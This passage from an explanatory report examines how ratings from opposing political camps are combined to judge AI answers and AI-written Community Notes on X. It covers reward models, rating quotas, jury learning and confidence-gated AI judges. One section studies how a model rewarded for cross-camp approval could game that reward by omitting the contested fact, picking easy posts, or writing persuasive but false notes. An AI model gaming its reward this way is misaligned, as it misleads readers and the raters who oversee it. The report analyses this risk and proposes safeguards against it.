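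### How often opposing groups agree about AI answers

Apparently no one has published how often opposing groups approve the same answer across a representative set of AI prompts, but several studies measure something close to it.

The largest study is the one on political slant mentioned earlier, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. Participants made 180,126 evaluations while comparing anonymous answers, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about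 four times that of Google's.

The parties therefore agreed about the direction of slant on 60% of the questions, but they may not have approved of the same answers, since a Democrat can notice that an answer leans left and still like it. The study's test of neutral answers is more relevant to approval. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality. Hall adds in *AI's Political Architecture*, his essay about the research, that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers. But he told Harrison that an answer people perceive as neutral may not be factually correct.

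In the neutrality study described at the start, Stray and colleagues measured approval directly. Treating the averages for GPT's default answers (0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives) as approval rates gives a Remesh score of 0.60 and a Polis score of 0.43. Answers that argued for one side score lower, below 0.5 on the Remesh formula and below 0.38 on the Polis formula. But even the default answers' scores are far below the 0.723 that Anthropic's statements needed, which suggests that agreement is much harder to reach on answers about contested policies than on general principles.

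*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the format of the question affects measured agreement. The researchers gave 20 Malaysians 107 prompts on Malaysian topics, such as religion and language. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and could accept as many of the answers as they liked. On 79.4% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three people. Making each person choose a single answer would have recorded disagreement among people who found several of the same answers acceptable.

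This result is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. The last column of the table shows what would happen if each participant had a 65% chance of accepting each answer at random.

| Result for a prompt | Observed | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|
| At least two answers accepted by a majority | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| One answer accepted by a majority | 19.6% | 17.2% |
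| No answer accepted by a majority | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| At least two answers accepted by all three people | 21.5% | 18.3% |

The observed figures are close to the random ones. The study shows that people often accept more than one answer, but it gives little evidence that they agree on which answers are acceptable. Chua and colleagues also assigned participants to prompts at random, without ensuring that different ethnic or regional groups judged the same prompt, so their figures don't measure agreement between groups.

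Agreement also depends on which answers people can choose from. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice: a standard answer from Meta's Llama model, a balanced one, and two that reflected opposite values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 AI models answered the same prompts in English, their answers consistently favored secular values and self-expression over tradition and security, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

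If a developer draws four answers from a typical model, the set includes one with traditional values only about 15% of the time. Otherwise, raters who want such an answer have nothing to approve, and the set may also lack a compromise that both groups would accept. Zhang and colleagues raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% by asking one model to write four answers that represent diverse values. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset of 233,319 comparisons, in which at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could use those prompts to calculate how often different groups choose the same answer.

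### What a model learns where raters disagree

When raters disagree about a post on X, the post gets no note. But a chatbot has to respond to a contested prompt, even if only by refusing, so when raters reach no verdict, something else determines how it responds.

A comparison without a verdict adds nothing to the reward model's training. The reward model will still score answers to similar prompts, using patterns from prompts on which the groups agreed. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for how these scores would change the language model under ideal conditions:

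new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(β × score)

β controls how strongly training follows the scores. Suppose a model initially gives a left-leaning answer to some prompt 70% of the time and a right-leaning one 30% of the time. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the split stays at 70–30. But suppose it scores the left-leaning answer 0.5 higher, perhaps because that answer's style resembles answers that both camps liked on other subjects. With β at 4, the odds in its favor grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model gives it nearly 95% of the time. Neither camp voted for that result.

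Withholding verdicts is therefore not neutral. Zhang and colleagues found that models already favor some values over others, and both parties perceived a left-leaning slant in most models. If developers train only on answers that both camps rate the same way, any slant on contested subjects may remain or even grow. The agreement rule would stop either camp from using its ratings to change the model, even to correct an existing slant.

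Training only on answers that the groups agree on also leaves less training data, as with the unanimous toxicity ratings described earlier. Developers could look for more cross-group ratings in other places, such as Community Notes, where raters from opposing camps already judge AI-written notes.

A developer can also fill the gap with its own policy. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its internal "north star for intended behavior" and lists public input as one source of feedback. The company had reasons not to adopt every preference in its survey. Participants judged individual answers, so they may not have considered wider risks, such as the use of a model for large-scale political persuasion. But the developer then has the final decision on the subjects where the public is divided. Hall similarly argues in his essay that without better tools for measuring bias, technology executives are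 left to choose their models' political direction.

A developer could instead treat disagreement as a reason to present both sides, since people in the slant study preferred neutral answers. This works better for values than for facts. For example, many people believed the false claim about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles, but presenting both sides of whether he received any would have misled users. Hall also warns that neutrality can reinforce the status quo and advises companies to decide which values they won't compromise on.

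### The case for more than one answer

Some researchers think a single agreed answer is the wrong goal. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Either year can be reasonable, depending on what the person asking means. A system that rewards only the more popular answer trains the model to drop the other one. Halpern and colleagues mention another criticism in their survey, that searching for broad agreement can favor bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

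One alternative is to train several reward models. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a set of reward models whose disagreements match those among people. If 60% of raters prefer X to Y, reward models with 60% of the total weight should also prefer X. The researchers measure the error on each pair of answers as

(share of reward models that prefer X − share of raters who prefer X)²

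When raters split 60–40, a single reward model can favor only one side, so its error is at least (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. With five equally weighted reward models, three can favor the majority's side and two the minority's, which matches the split with no error.

The method doesn't require anyone to define the camps. The researchers proved that a small set of reward models is enough for a good approximation, and that the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the error allowed. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard, so they built sets one model at a time, training each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. In their tests, these sets had lower error than the best possible single reward model.

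The company then uses each reward model to train a separate version of the language model. It can show users the answers from all the versions, combine those answers into one statement, let users choose the version that suits them, or pick a version at random with probability proportional to its weight. With any of these methods, users get a response to contested prompts without the camps having to agree.

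The method's percentages alone don't show which opinions the same people hold. If raters split evenly on an abortion answer and on a gun-control answer, the same people may have been on one side both times, or the two splits may have been unrelated. A reward model could therefore combine opinions that few real people hold together. The researchers also show how to remove reward models that differ sharply from most people's preferences, though this reduces accuracy somewhat. Removing them keeps out extreme views, but whoever decides how much difference to allow also decides which minorities the system represents.

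Letting users choose a version could also create echo chambers, a risk that both Hall and the researchers acknowledge. A more serious problem is that matching the split among raters treats factual mistakes like differences in values. If 30% of raters preferred an answer with a false vote count, reward models with 30% of the weight are meant to score it higher too. Multiple reward models are therefore better suited to questions about values than to factual questions, which still need a check on whether the answer is true.

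## AI-written notes judged by human raters from opposing camps

When camps disagree about facts, a platform can keep the agreement rule and try to give raters better notes. An accurate note may fail because it sounds partisan or cites a weak source, and a language model can produce a more neutral one within minutes. AI systems now write more than half of the notes X displays, and human raters still decide which notes appear.

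### Supernotes

In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) tested AI-written notes before X let AI systems propose them. About nine in ten posts with a proposed note never got an approved one. The researchers suspected that many notes sounded one-sided and that useful context was often scattered across several notes. For example, three notes on a post saying that President Biden would cancel medical debt had no verdict. One contributor wrote that Biden lacked the authority, another wrote only that he wouldn't do it, and a third cited a plan to remove medical debt from credit reports.

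The system combined such notes in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 100 drafts from different selections of the existing notes.
2. The system discarded drafts that were biased or speculative, ran over 280 characters, or contained links absent from the existing notes.
3. A neural network trained on 2.1 million past ratings predicted how a random sample of contributors would rate each draft, using each contributor's viewpoint factor and usual leniency.
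4. The Community Notes formula turned the predicted ratings into a note intercept, and the system chose the draft with the highest one.

De and colleagues tested this simulated jury on real notes, and it picked the highest-scoring note on a post 70% of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing. They then showed people the Supernote and the best existing note for each of 100 posts, without revealing which was which. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up, they found Supernotes more helpful than AI summaries chosen without the jury 61.5% of the time, so the selection step made the notes more helpful than good writing alone did.

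A note can be preferred to another and still fall short of X's approval threshold, so the experiment doesn't show how many Supernotes would have met it. The method also can't add sources that contributors missed or produce notes for posts that have no proposed notes. In the Grok comparison described earlier, nearly three-quarters of false posts had no critical note.

### How AI writers earn the right to propose notes

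X opened note writing to automated accounts in July 2025, according to the news site Indicator, and admitted the first AI writer on September 2. Miller and colleagues report that, under the rules in force in June 2026, developers ran their own AI writers, which received lists of posts that users had asked to have checked. Raters saw a label on each AI-generated note.

A new AI writer must first pass three checks on its 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must contain working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. The third check uses a model trained on past ratings to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 later submitted notes to raters.

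X then sets a daily quota based on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (approved notes − rejected notes) ÷ all notes

The main calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer's daily limit doesn't shrink because few people saw a post. A hit rate of 6% allows 22 notes a day, 10% allows 50, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average a hit rate of 1.4% (10.4% approved minus 9.0% rejected), and an AI writer with that rate would be allowed only about five notes a day.

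The quota discourages spam, but it also discourages work on divisive subjects. If raters can't agree on a note, it still counts in the denominator of the writer's hit rate, so it lowers the rate even if the note is accurate. Suppose a writer has a hit rate of 20% on scams and 6% on elections. Specializing in elections would cut its quota from 500 notes a day to 22.

### Filters that save raters' time

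AI writers could easily make the shortage of ratings worse, so the largest one, the Community Writer, tries to predict which notes will fail. X's Community Notes team built it and runs it through the same interface and under the same quota as outside developers.

One model predicts whether a post is likely to end up with an approved note. Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts and either draft notes or decline. Other models reject drafts that seem unhelpful, repeat recent mistakes, or cite pages that don't match the post's images. Over four weeks in June 2026, these filters removed nearly all the posts in the largest feed:

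| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the first filter | 116,649 |
| Received a draft | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Had an approved note | 946 |

Across all feeds that month, the Community Writer accounted for 41% of proposed notes and 52% of approved notes, but received only 22% of ratings. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that were approved, compared with 17% for notes by X's top writers.

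The saving comes with lower coverage. In the largest feed, the first filter excluded about a quarter of the posts on which human notes won approval. The Community Writer also deletes its own notes if it predicts from early ratings that they will fail. It checks every minute, and can delete a note after only three ratings if the prediction is confident enough. The prediction takes raters' viewpoints into account, but a few early ratings from opponents might still lead it to delete a note before the note's supporters see it.

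### Whether both camps prefer AI notes

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, including 31,464 by 24 AI accounts. X approved 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. On political subjects, the rates were 15.8% for AI notes and 5.7% for human notes.

AI and human writers worked on different posts, so these figures may not show that better writing can overcome much of the disagreement between camps. AI writers chose from posts that users had already flagged, and they could submit a note only if they classified the post as misleading. About 18% of human notes classified the post as not misleading.

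Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI-written and human-written notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, they ran an AI writer that used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The AI writer produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. In total, 42,521 people submitted 108,169 ratings of the two sets.

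X approved 18.02% of the human notes and 13.07% of the AI notes. But the AI notes often arrived later, because X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical AI note had 22 ratings and the typical human note had 51. The Community Notes algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, so a note that arrives late and gets fewer ratings is less likely to be approved.

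To correct for this, Li and Bakker first compared individual ratings on the scale from 0 to 1, allowing for each rater's leniency. The AI notes' advantage depended on who was rating:

| Raters | AI notes' advantage over human notes |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.012 |

A second version of the model used each rater's exact viewpoint factor f, which is negative on the left and positive on the right:

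AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The AI notes' advantage over human notes disappears at a rater factor of about 0.55 on the right, but only at about −1 on the left. On this estimate, raters to the right of 0.55 would prefer the human notes. The study doesn't establish why. The AI notes cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes much more often than the human notes did, and some right-leaning raters may distrust those outlets or AI-written notes in general.

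By the earlier approximation, gains of 0.095 on the left and 0.012 on the right would raise the note intercept by their average, about 0.05. An increase that small would help only notes already close to the approval threshold.

For their other correction, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes. Approval went to 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both shares were low because this method left few ratings per note.

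People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave the two the same rating 71.0% of the time, rated the AI note higher 15.8% of the time, and rated the human note higher 13.2% of the time. This suggests that much of the gap in the R Street figures comes from which posts the AI writers chose, although Li and Bakker tested only one AI writer and others may be better.

Raters' reasons are consistent with a modest improvement in style. Raters were more likely to say that AI notes had good sources (58.2% versus 51.2%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4% versus 22.3%). But they were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% versus 25.7%), often because the note corrected a joke or an opinion. The AI notes' advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and small or absent on posts about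 AI-generated content.

### What more ratings could achieve

AI notes received 304 ratings for each one approved, compared with 908 for human notes, according to R Street Institute. Most of the threefold difference is because AI notes were about twice as likely to be approved. The rest is because they received fewer ratings each, an average of 55 compared with 81. Some of the raters' effort was still wasted, as they marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, in about 16% of all the ratings those notes received.

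R Street also estimated how many more AI notes would appear if raters had time to review them all. It counted 7,040 undecided AI notes as under-reviewed and projected that 6,193 of them would be approved, based on the 88.8% approval rate among AI notes with a verdict.

That projection is probably much too high, because it assumes that all 7,040 waiting notes would reach a verdict. By R Street's own figures, about 15,500 other AI notes had no verdict because their support came mainly from one side. Including them with the 6,391 notes that had a verdict lowers the approval rate from 88.8% to about 26%. At that rate, rating the waiting notes would produce about 1,800 approvals. More ratings would still raise coverage, but disagreement would block most of the notes.

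In X's collaborative notes, a lack of ratings can cancel an improvement in quality. In this format, introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions written by May 5, covering 10,600 posts.

After feedback, final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticized a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoint factors led to smaller improvements.

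Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes won approval, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. A typical collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions, half the number that approval effectively requires. Each revision also counts as a new note that people must rate again, and only 40.9% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some information from the old ratings over to the new version.

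### New coverage or replacement

AI writers raise coverage only if they reach posts that humans would have left without a note. Humans kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month during the period R Street studied, which suggests that AI notes mostly added to human notes rather than replacing them. Collaborative notes also reached neglected posts, since 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other kind.

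By June 2026, AI notes had a larger role. Of the posts with an approved note, 42% had received proposed notes only from AI and 30% only from people, according to Miller and colleagues. They conclude that AI notes add to human ones, but they also suggest that people saw the AI notes, found them helpful and decided not to write their own. If so, some of the AI notes replaced notes that people would otherwise have written.

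A rough calculation suggests that both effects occurred. The 86% rise in daily approvals means that for every 100 notes approved before AI writers arrived, 186 were approved afterward. If the Community Writer wrote 52% of them, as it did in June, everyone else wrote about 89. Approved human notes would have fallen by at least 11%, a small loss compared with the overall gain. AI writers may not have caused all of that decline. Indicator cites research by Renault and colleagues that found a substantial drop in proposed notes after users could ask Grok to check posts directly, though this doesn't establish cause either.

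AI writers also covered a different mix of subjects from human writers. They flagged manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for humans, and largely left cryptocurrency scams to humans. In Miller and colleagues' breakdown of ten topics, most approved AI notes were on posts where no human had proposed a note. Human notes often did well on fast-changing events and subjects that required cultural knowledge.

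Election rumors remain difficult. Both AI and human notes failed on the Los Angeles vote count, and AI writers had been active for a year when NewsGuard found few notes on false midterm posts.

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a problem that arises before any rater sees a note. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often answer rumors on social networks that DiResta's bot can't read. The bot then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the information elsewhere. This delay matters most on election day, when officials have little time to publish explanations.

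### Training a model on ratings from opposing camps

A developer could train a model to write notes that both camps will accept, instead of filtering drafts afterwards. Li, De and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from community feedback in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. A reward model predicts how different types of contributors would rate a draft. The system combines those predictions into an expected note intercept, and training makes the model more likely to write drafts with high expected intercepts.

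In an invented example, camp A supplies 80% of the raters. A blunt correction would get approval from 95% of camp A and 30% of camp B, while a milder one would get it from 75% of each camp.

| | Blunt correction | Milder correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval among all raters | 82% | 75% |
| Expected note intercept (with a baseline of 0.3) | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Ordinary training on pooled ratings would favor the blunt version, while community feedback would favor the milder one. The method also makes better use of data than training only on verdicts, because a note without a verdict still has an intercept. The model can therefore learn from the large majority of notes that raters leave undecided.

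X already uses a related approach. One of the two Grok models in the Community Writer received extra training on what contributors had found helpful.

### What a model rewarded for approval might learn

If the milder correction gives the same facts in less hostile words, the reward has worked as intended. But a model could also earn the reward by leaving out the fact that divides the camps. Suppose a post blames a vaccine for a series of deaths. One camp might reject a note saying that investigators found no link. Both camps might accept a note saying, truthfully, that health agencies continue to monitor the vaccine's safety, but that note doesn't correct the post.

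Li and colleagues similarly warn that models might settle on a bland, inoffensive style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. This would add variety, but a novel note can still omit the contested fact.

A model or its developer can also avoid disagreement by choosing easier posts. The Community Writer's first filter selects posts for their predicted chance of getting an approved note, and the quota rewards this choice. Mahadevan, in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, describes an AI writer that instead seeks out claims about US politics. He expects it to have a low helpfulness rating, which under X's formula would keep its quota small however accurate its notes were.

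Persuasive notes that are wrong are harder to detect, and Li and colleagues warn that models might learn to write them and to find apparent evidence for almost any claim. So far, raters have caught some obvious errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that raters kept from appearing, which placed a September 2025 incident "after Trump's presidency ended", although he was then in his second term. Raters also never approved an AI note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

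Raters could approve more inaccurate notes if the notes were better written. Suppose 90% of an AI writer's notes are accurate, and raters approve 20% of the accurate notes and 2% of the inaccurate ones. The approval rate is then 18.2%, and precision, the share of approved notes that are accurate, is 98.9%. If training makes all the notes more convincing, raters might approve 30% of the accurate ones and 15% of the inaccurate ones. The approval rate would rise to 28.5%, which X would reward with a larger quota, but precision would fall to 94.7%.

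The published evaluations could not detect such a change because they measure success mainly by raters' responses. Li and Bakker did find that their AI writer cited somewhat more reliable websites than human writers did, but a note can misrepresent a reliable source. The COVID-19 accuracy study described earlier predates AI writers.

Li and colleagues propose helping raters by having one AI system attack a note and another defend it. This could expose false quotations and missing evidence if raters have time to read the arguments. A more direct safeguard would be to have outside experts check a random sample of approved AI notes, and to penalize the AI in training for the errors they find.

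### Who runs the AI writers

A few AI accounts quickly came to write a large share of visible notes. In late 2025, CJR reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that became visible each day. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

At the time, outsiders did not know who ran most of these accounts. Indicator described a small group of hobbyists and researchers, and R Street believed that small operators, often individuals, had deployed the most productive writers. In October, DiResta reported that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers. This fits what Miller and colleagues describe, since their Community Writer uses several accounts and produced 52% of approved notes in June.

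The concentration lets X fix a mistake in all its writers at once, and its published code and prompts reveal more about its methods than outsiders know about most human contributors. But a shared error or bias can also affect half of the visible notes. Both of the Community Writer's drafting models are versions of Grok. Social Media Today reports that Elon Musk called Grok's sourcing "terrible" because it relied on outlets he distrusted, and promised to overhaul it.

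### Control over which notes get written

Human raters still judge the notes, so X can't publish a partisan note simply by writing it. But raters can approve only the notes that someone proposes, so a dominant writer can influence which falsehoods go uncorrected without controlling any ratings.

Suppose supporters of each camp publish 1,000 false posts, and raters approve 20% of the accurate notes on each camp's posts. An AI writer proposes accurate notes on 600 of camp A's posts and 300 of camp B's, and nobody else writes any.

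| | Camp A's false posts | Camp B's false posts |
|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 600 | 300 |
| Notes approved | 120 | 60 |
| Publication rate of proposed notes | 20% | 20% |
| Share of false posts with an approved note | 12% | 6% |

Every note is accurate and has support from both camps, and the publication rate is the same for each camp. Only the last row, which counts all false posts, shows that camp A gets corrected twice as often as camp B. Neither camp's preferences decide the verdicts, so this isn't capture in the strict sense, but the effect on readers is much like that of one camp blocking corrections more often than the other.

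The imbalance can arise without anyone intending it, because a filter trained on past approvals will favor the kinds of posts on which notes have succeeded. If one camp has often blocked corrections of its own side, the filter may learn to skip that side's posts, and the AI writer will stop proposing notes that raters might now accept.

X's design limits this power in some ways. Users' requests, not the Community Writer, determine which posts enter the feeds, and anyone who qualifies can run a competing AI writer. Human contributors can write about any post, including those that the AI writers skip. But Li and colleagues warn that people may lose interest in writing notes if AI systems produce most of them. X also sets the admission tests, quotas and feeds for the competing AI writers.

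Apparently no one has published a comparison of how often X's AI writers propose notes on false posts from each camp. Outside researchers could make one by drawing a random sample of posts from both sides, checking the claims, and counting how many of each side's false posts received a proposed note from an AI writer. The sample would have to come from outside X's feeds, because those feeds leave out posts that nobody asked X to check.

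## Predicting each group's ratings and sending uncertain cases to people

AI writers can propose more notes, but people still have to rate them. Chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale, because people rate only a tiny share of their answers. One solution is to collect a modest number of human ratings and train a model to predict the rest. Another is to let an AI judge decide the cases it is confident about and leave the others to people.

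### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a comment. They used 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 raters had also given their gender, race, politics and other details. The system works in four steps:

1. The model learns from the comment's text, the rater's groups and the rater's own past ratings, much as a film site learns what a viewer likes.
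2. The person running the system fills the seats of a jury, for example with six liberals and six conservatives.
3. The system draws raters from the dataset who fit those seats, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions.
4. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median jury's score. A score of 1 or more counts as toxic.

The predictions were off from individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. A version given each rater's groups but not their identity was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using the rater's identity. The error for Black raters fell from 1.12 to 0.65, close to the error for other groups.

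Gordon and colleagues then asked content moderators to choose juries. The 16 juries they analyzed changed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly by giving more seats to groups that were rare in the data. The changed decisions tended to be about divisive comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose classification changed, compared with 37.2% of the time about the rest.

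Jury learning always reaches a verdict because it averages the jurors' scores. Suppose six liberal jurors would rate a comment 2.0 and six conservative jurors would rate it 0.2. The average is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so the comment counts as toxic even though half the jury sees almost nothing wrong with it. Replacing one liberal with a conservative lowers the average to 0.95 and reverses the verdict. Whoever chooses the jurors can therefore decide the verdict. A developer could instead require both groups' averages to fall on the same side of 1, which would leave this comment without a verdict.

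Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. They also recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it.

Later models predict ratings somewhat better. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports matching or beating jury learning on every dataset tested, with the clearest gains on safety ratings, where raters disagreed most.

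Researchers still dispute how much demographic details help predict a person's ratings. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which single attributes such as age did not improve predictions, but finds that combinations of attributes do. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), five similar comments by the same person predicted that person's judgments better than demographics did. This supports inferring groups from past behavior, as Community Notes does, although new raters have no history.

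### Deciding only when the judge is confident

A language model can also judge answers directly and decline the uncertain cases. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, designed such a system for choosing the better of two answers:

1. **Estimate confidence.** The system asks the judge model the same question up to five times, each time showing it examples of a different person's past choices. It averages the probabilities that the model gives. Confidence is low when these simulated annotators disagree.
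2. **Calibrate a threshold.** The judge also rates several hundred comparisons that people have already labeled. Starting with a very strict threshold, the system lowers it step by step and stops before the judge's disagreement with people might exceed a chosen limit, α.
3. **Decide above the threshold.** The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough.
4. **Escalate the rest.** A stronger model with its own threshold considers the remaining comparisons. If the strongest model is also unsure, there is no verdict.

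The system guarantees that

P(judge agrees with people | judge decides) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that an unrepresentative calibration sample makes the threshold too lenient.

Suppose a single judge decides 200 calibration comparisons at some threshold and disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 10%, but with δ at 0.1 the upper limit on the true rate is about 13%, so the threshold is strict enough for a target of 85% agreement but not for 90%.

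Jung and colleagues tested the method on real chatbot conversations, using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as successively stronger judges. GPT-4 matched people's choices about 78% of the time when it had to decide every comparison. With a target of 85% agreement, the three-model system decided 63.2% of the comparisons and matched people's choices on 85.8% of those. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90%, it decided 55.7% of the comparisons.

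The researchers also calibrated the system on answers from one set of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. The results show how quickly coverage falls as the target rises:

| Target agreement | Measured agreement | Coverage of test comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% |

Newer judges would probably decide more comparisons, but coverage can rise only so far because people themselves disagree. Jung and colleagues collected several human labels per comparison and found that people disagreed more on the comparisons the system declined to decide. On average, 81.5% of people chose the majority's answer on those, compared with 90.2% on the ones it decided.

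The guarantee also depends on how well the judge's confidence predicts its agreement with people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* notes that disagreement may not fall steadily as confidence rises, and trains a separate model to estimate confidence. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the approach to choices among more than two answers.

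*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web for evidence before abstaining. It flags the remaining cases for human review, but the researchers did not have people review them. Jung and colleagues' system also leaves some cases that no model decides. These guarantees therefore don't cover the cases that most need human review.

### A guarantee for each camp

Jung and colleagues' guarantee defines agreement with people as matching the majority label. Suppose camp A has 70% of the raters, camp B has the rest, and a judge decides 1,000 comparisons. The camps prefer the same answer in 700 comparisons and opposite answers in 300. A judge that always chooses camp A's favorite agrees with the majority 100% of the time but with camp B only 70%.

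A guarantee for a cross-group agreement rule would have to be

P(verdict matches camp A's majority and camp B's majority | judge decides) ≥ 1 − α

A developer would need enough raters from both camps on every calibration comparison, and would count an error whenever the verdict differed from either camp's majority. Separate guarantees for the two camps would be weaker, because if each camp could disagree with 10% of the verdicts, up to 20% could go against at least one camp.

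Coverage would fall. If the camps prefer opposite answers in 30% of the pool, even a perfect judge with a 90% precision target could decide at most 78% of the pool (0.70/0.90). To reach that limit, it would have to decide some comparisons against one camp.

The guarantee is also an average over all subjects. If elections account for 5% of the verdicts, all of them could go against camp B without exceeding a 10% limit. Contested subjects therefore need their own calibration samples. A verdict that matches both camps may still be wrong, so measuring precision would require an outside check.

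### Panels of AI judges

Using several AI judges looks like a cheap way to get independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise this above about 2.6 (1/0.391).

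The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings. Panels of ten human annotators provided about as much information as an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though this estimate treats annotators as interchangeable.

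*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten openly available models, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Varying the developer, the prompt or the training run did not remove the shared errors. A platform that assigned one AI judge to each camp would therefore risk approving mistakes that both judges share.

The panels look better when compared with individual people. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) selects a different AI jury for each item. On summaries, the jury generally tracked the average human score better than the weaker of three annotators did, but rarely better than the best. This comparison favors the annotators because their scores are part of the average.

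Agreement between AI judges can still be useful for training. Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, had two reward models compare 10,000 pairs of good answers and kept the roughly 6,000 pairs on which they agreed. A language model trained on those pairs averaged 55.9% on two chat benchmarks. Training on all 10,000 pairs gave an average of 54.7% with one reward model's choices and 56.4% with the other's, so dropping about 40% of the data did little harm. But the two reward models did not represent opposing political camps, so the result may not apply to subjects on which those camps disagree.

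### Personas in place of raters

A developer could also skip recruiting raters and tell a model to answer as a member of each group. Some research already uses such personas in place of people. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined ten AI judges to predict the preference scores given by 14 personas played by a language model. The system explained about 58% of the variation in those scores, but this doesn't show how well it predicts human preferences.

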